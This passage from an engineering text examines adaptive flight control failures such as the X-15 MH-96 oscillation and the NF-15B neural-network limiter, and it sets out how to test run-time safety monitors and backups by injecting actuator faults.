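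The aircraft entered a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, 92 seconds after the switch to manual control, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second, their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The system had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. A high gain turns a small error into a large, fast command that a rate-limited surface can't follow. The surface's correction then lags by up to a quarter of a cycle and adds to the motion it should oppose, as the late corrections from the boat's thrusters did.

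Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging the MH-96 at the switch to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also blame the untested experiment, the confusing display and ground control's failure to abort the flight, so the adaptive controller was only one of several causes. Their most useful finding for handovers is that moving to another stick left the failing system connected to the control surfaces. Switching to manual control should disconnect that system automatically, so that an overloaded pilot doesn't have to remember a separate step.

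Interest in adaptive control continued after the accident. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, then designed a new adaptive controller. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) changed the adaptation rules to account for actuator limits of both kinds. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

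Stopping seems the better default for any machine that is safe at rest, because a stopped robot does little harm compared with a badly adapted one. For a machine that has to keep moving, the NF-15B's design is more persuasive than either extreme. It let the network adapt, but with limited authority, under a separate monitor that didn't adapt, and with conventional controls ready to take over.

### How the safeguard can fail

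Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test with a neural network and a run-time safeguard. They looked for control actions that are missing when needed, present when they shouldn't be, too early or too late, or too long or too short. A trip can go wrong in any of these ways. The 6 g trip on the NF-15B was too late. In a simulated roll hardover, the same monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit even though the response was unacceptable. A trip that ends too soon produces the repeated switching described above.

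A needless trip does the most harm during a critical manoeuvre. The aircraft in the earlier example flies at 300 knots and must move 700 metres sideways in 20 seconds. Turning at 1.7 degrees per second would move it about 890 metres. If a false alarm after 10 seconds makes the backup level the wings, the aircraft flies straight for the remaining time and moves only about 680 metres sideways. It then passes too close, even though the backup worked as designed.

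The NF-15B's floating limiter had this weakness too. In some simulations it disengaged the network within a few computing steps of engagement or during the manoeuvre, typically with the largest simulated failures, when a pilot would most want the network's help. The artificial stick inputs were part of the cause, and the team worked around the problem by using recorded inputs from real pilots. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* reports that the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. This is reassuring for ordinary flying, but a pilot may well make such inputs in an emergency.

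The backup may depend on the part that broke. If a drone's learned controller and its backup use the same four rotors, switching to the backup can't make up for a lost propeller. For each actuator, the engineer should list which backups still work if it fails. An actuator with no such backup needs a spare, a different form of backup such as a parachute, or an operating area where a crash is acceptable.

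### Injecting faults

The only convincing way to check the alarm and the handover is to cause faults on purpose. The basic faults to test are an actuator that is stuck, slow, weak or reversed. For each, the engineer records the time to the alarm, the time until the backup is in control, and the outcome. The figures below use the simple monitor from the previous section, with a threshold of 2 units, a persistence time of 0.2 seconds and no rate limit. The fault begins as the command jumps from 0 to 10 units. The vehicle travels at 20 m/s, and the backup takes control 0.1 seconds after the alarm.

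| Injected fault | Alarm | Backup in control | Distance by then | If the backup steers with the same actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at zero | 0.37 s | 0.47 s | 9 m | No steering |
| Half strength | 0.45 s | 0.55 s | 11 m | Turns too widely |
| Time constant tripled | 0.42 s | 0.52 s | 10 m | May swing from side to side |
| Reversed | 0.33 s | 0.43 s | 9 m | Each correction steers it further off course |

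The reversed actuator causes the earliest alarm and possibly the worst outcome, so detection time alone is a poor measure of safety. A backup that stops the vehicle with separate brakes would handle all four faults, given enough room. The alarm has to latch because the slow actuator eventually catches up with its command. Its residual falls below the threshold about 1.5 seconds after the command, although the actuator is still slow.

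When a fault occurs matters as much as its type. Larson and colleagues simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time until they reached the end, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They set the pass mark at 80% of the airframe's design load to allow for errors in the model. They didn't fly conditions that failed this test unless further analysis with real pilots' inputs cleared them. In one case with a simulated control failure, the acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the floating limiter and 11 g without it. The 11 g peak would have put more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage.

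The series should also include an actuator that jams for a few seconds and then comes free, to test whether the command grows during the jam. Runs without faults at the edge of the performance envelope should be included to count needless trips. Other tests should introduce faults in the monitor and switch, such as late messages, a frozen sensor reading or a crashed computer.

Some faults are safe enough to inject into the real machine. The NF-15B's pilots could select a locked stabilator or an altered control gain from a cockpit display, and cancel it from there too. On a smaller vehicle, software can hold, weaken, delay or reverse the command on its way to the actuator. The software must make this change after the point where the monitor reads the command.
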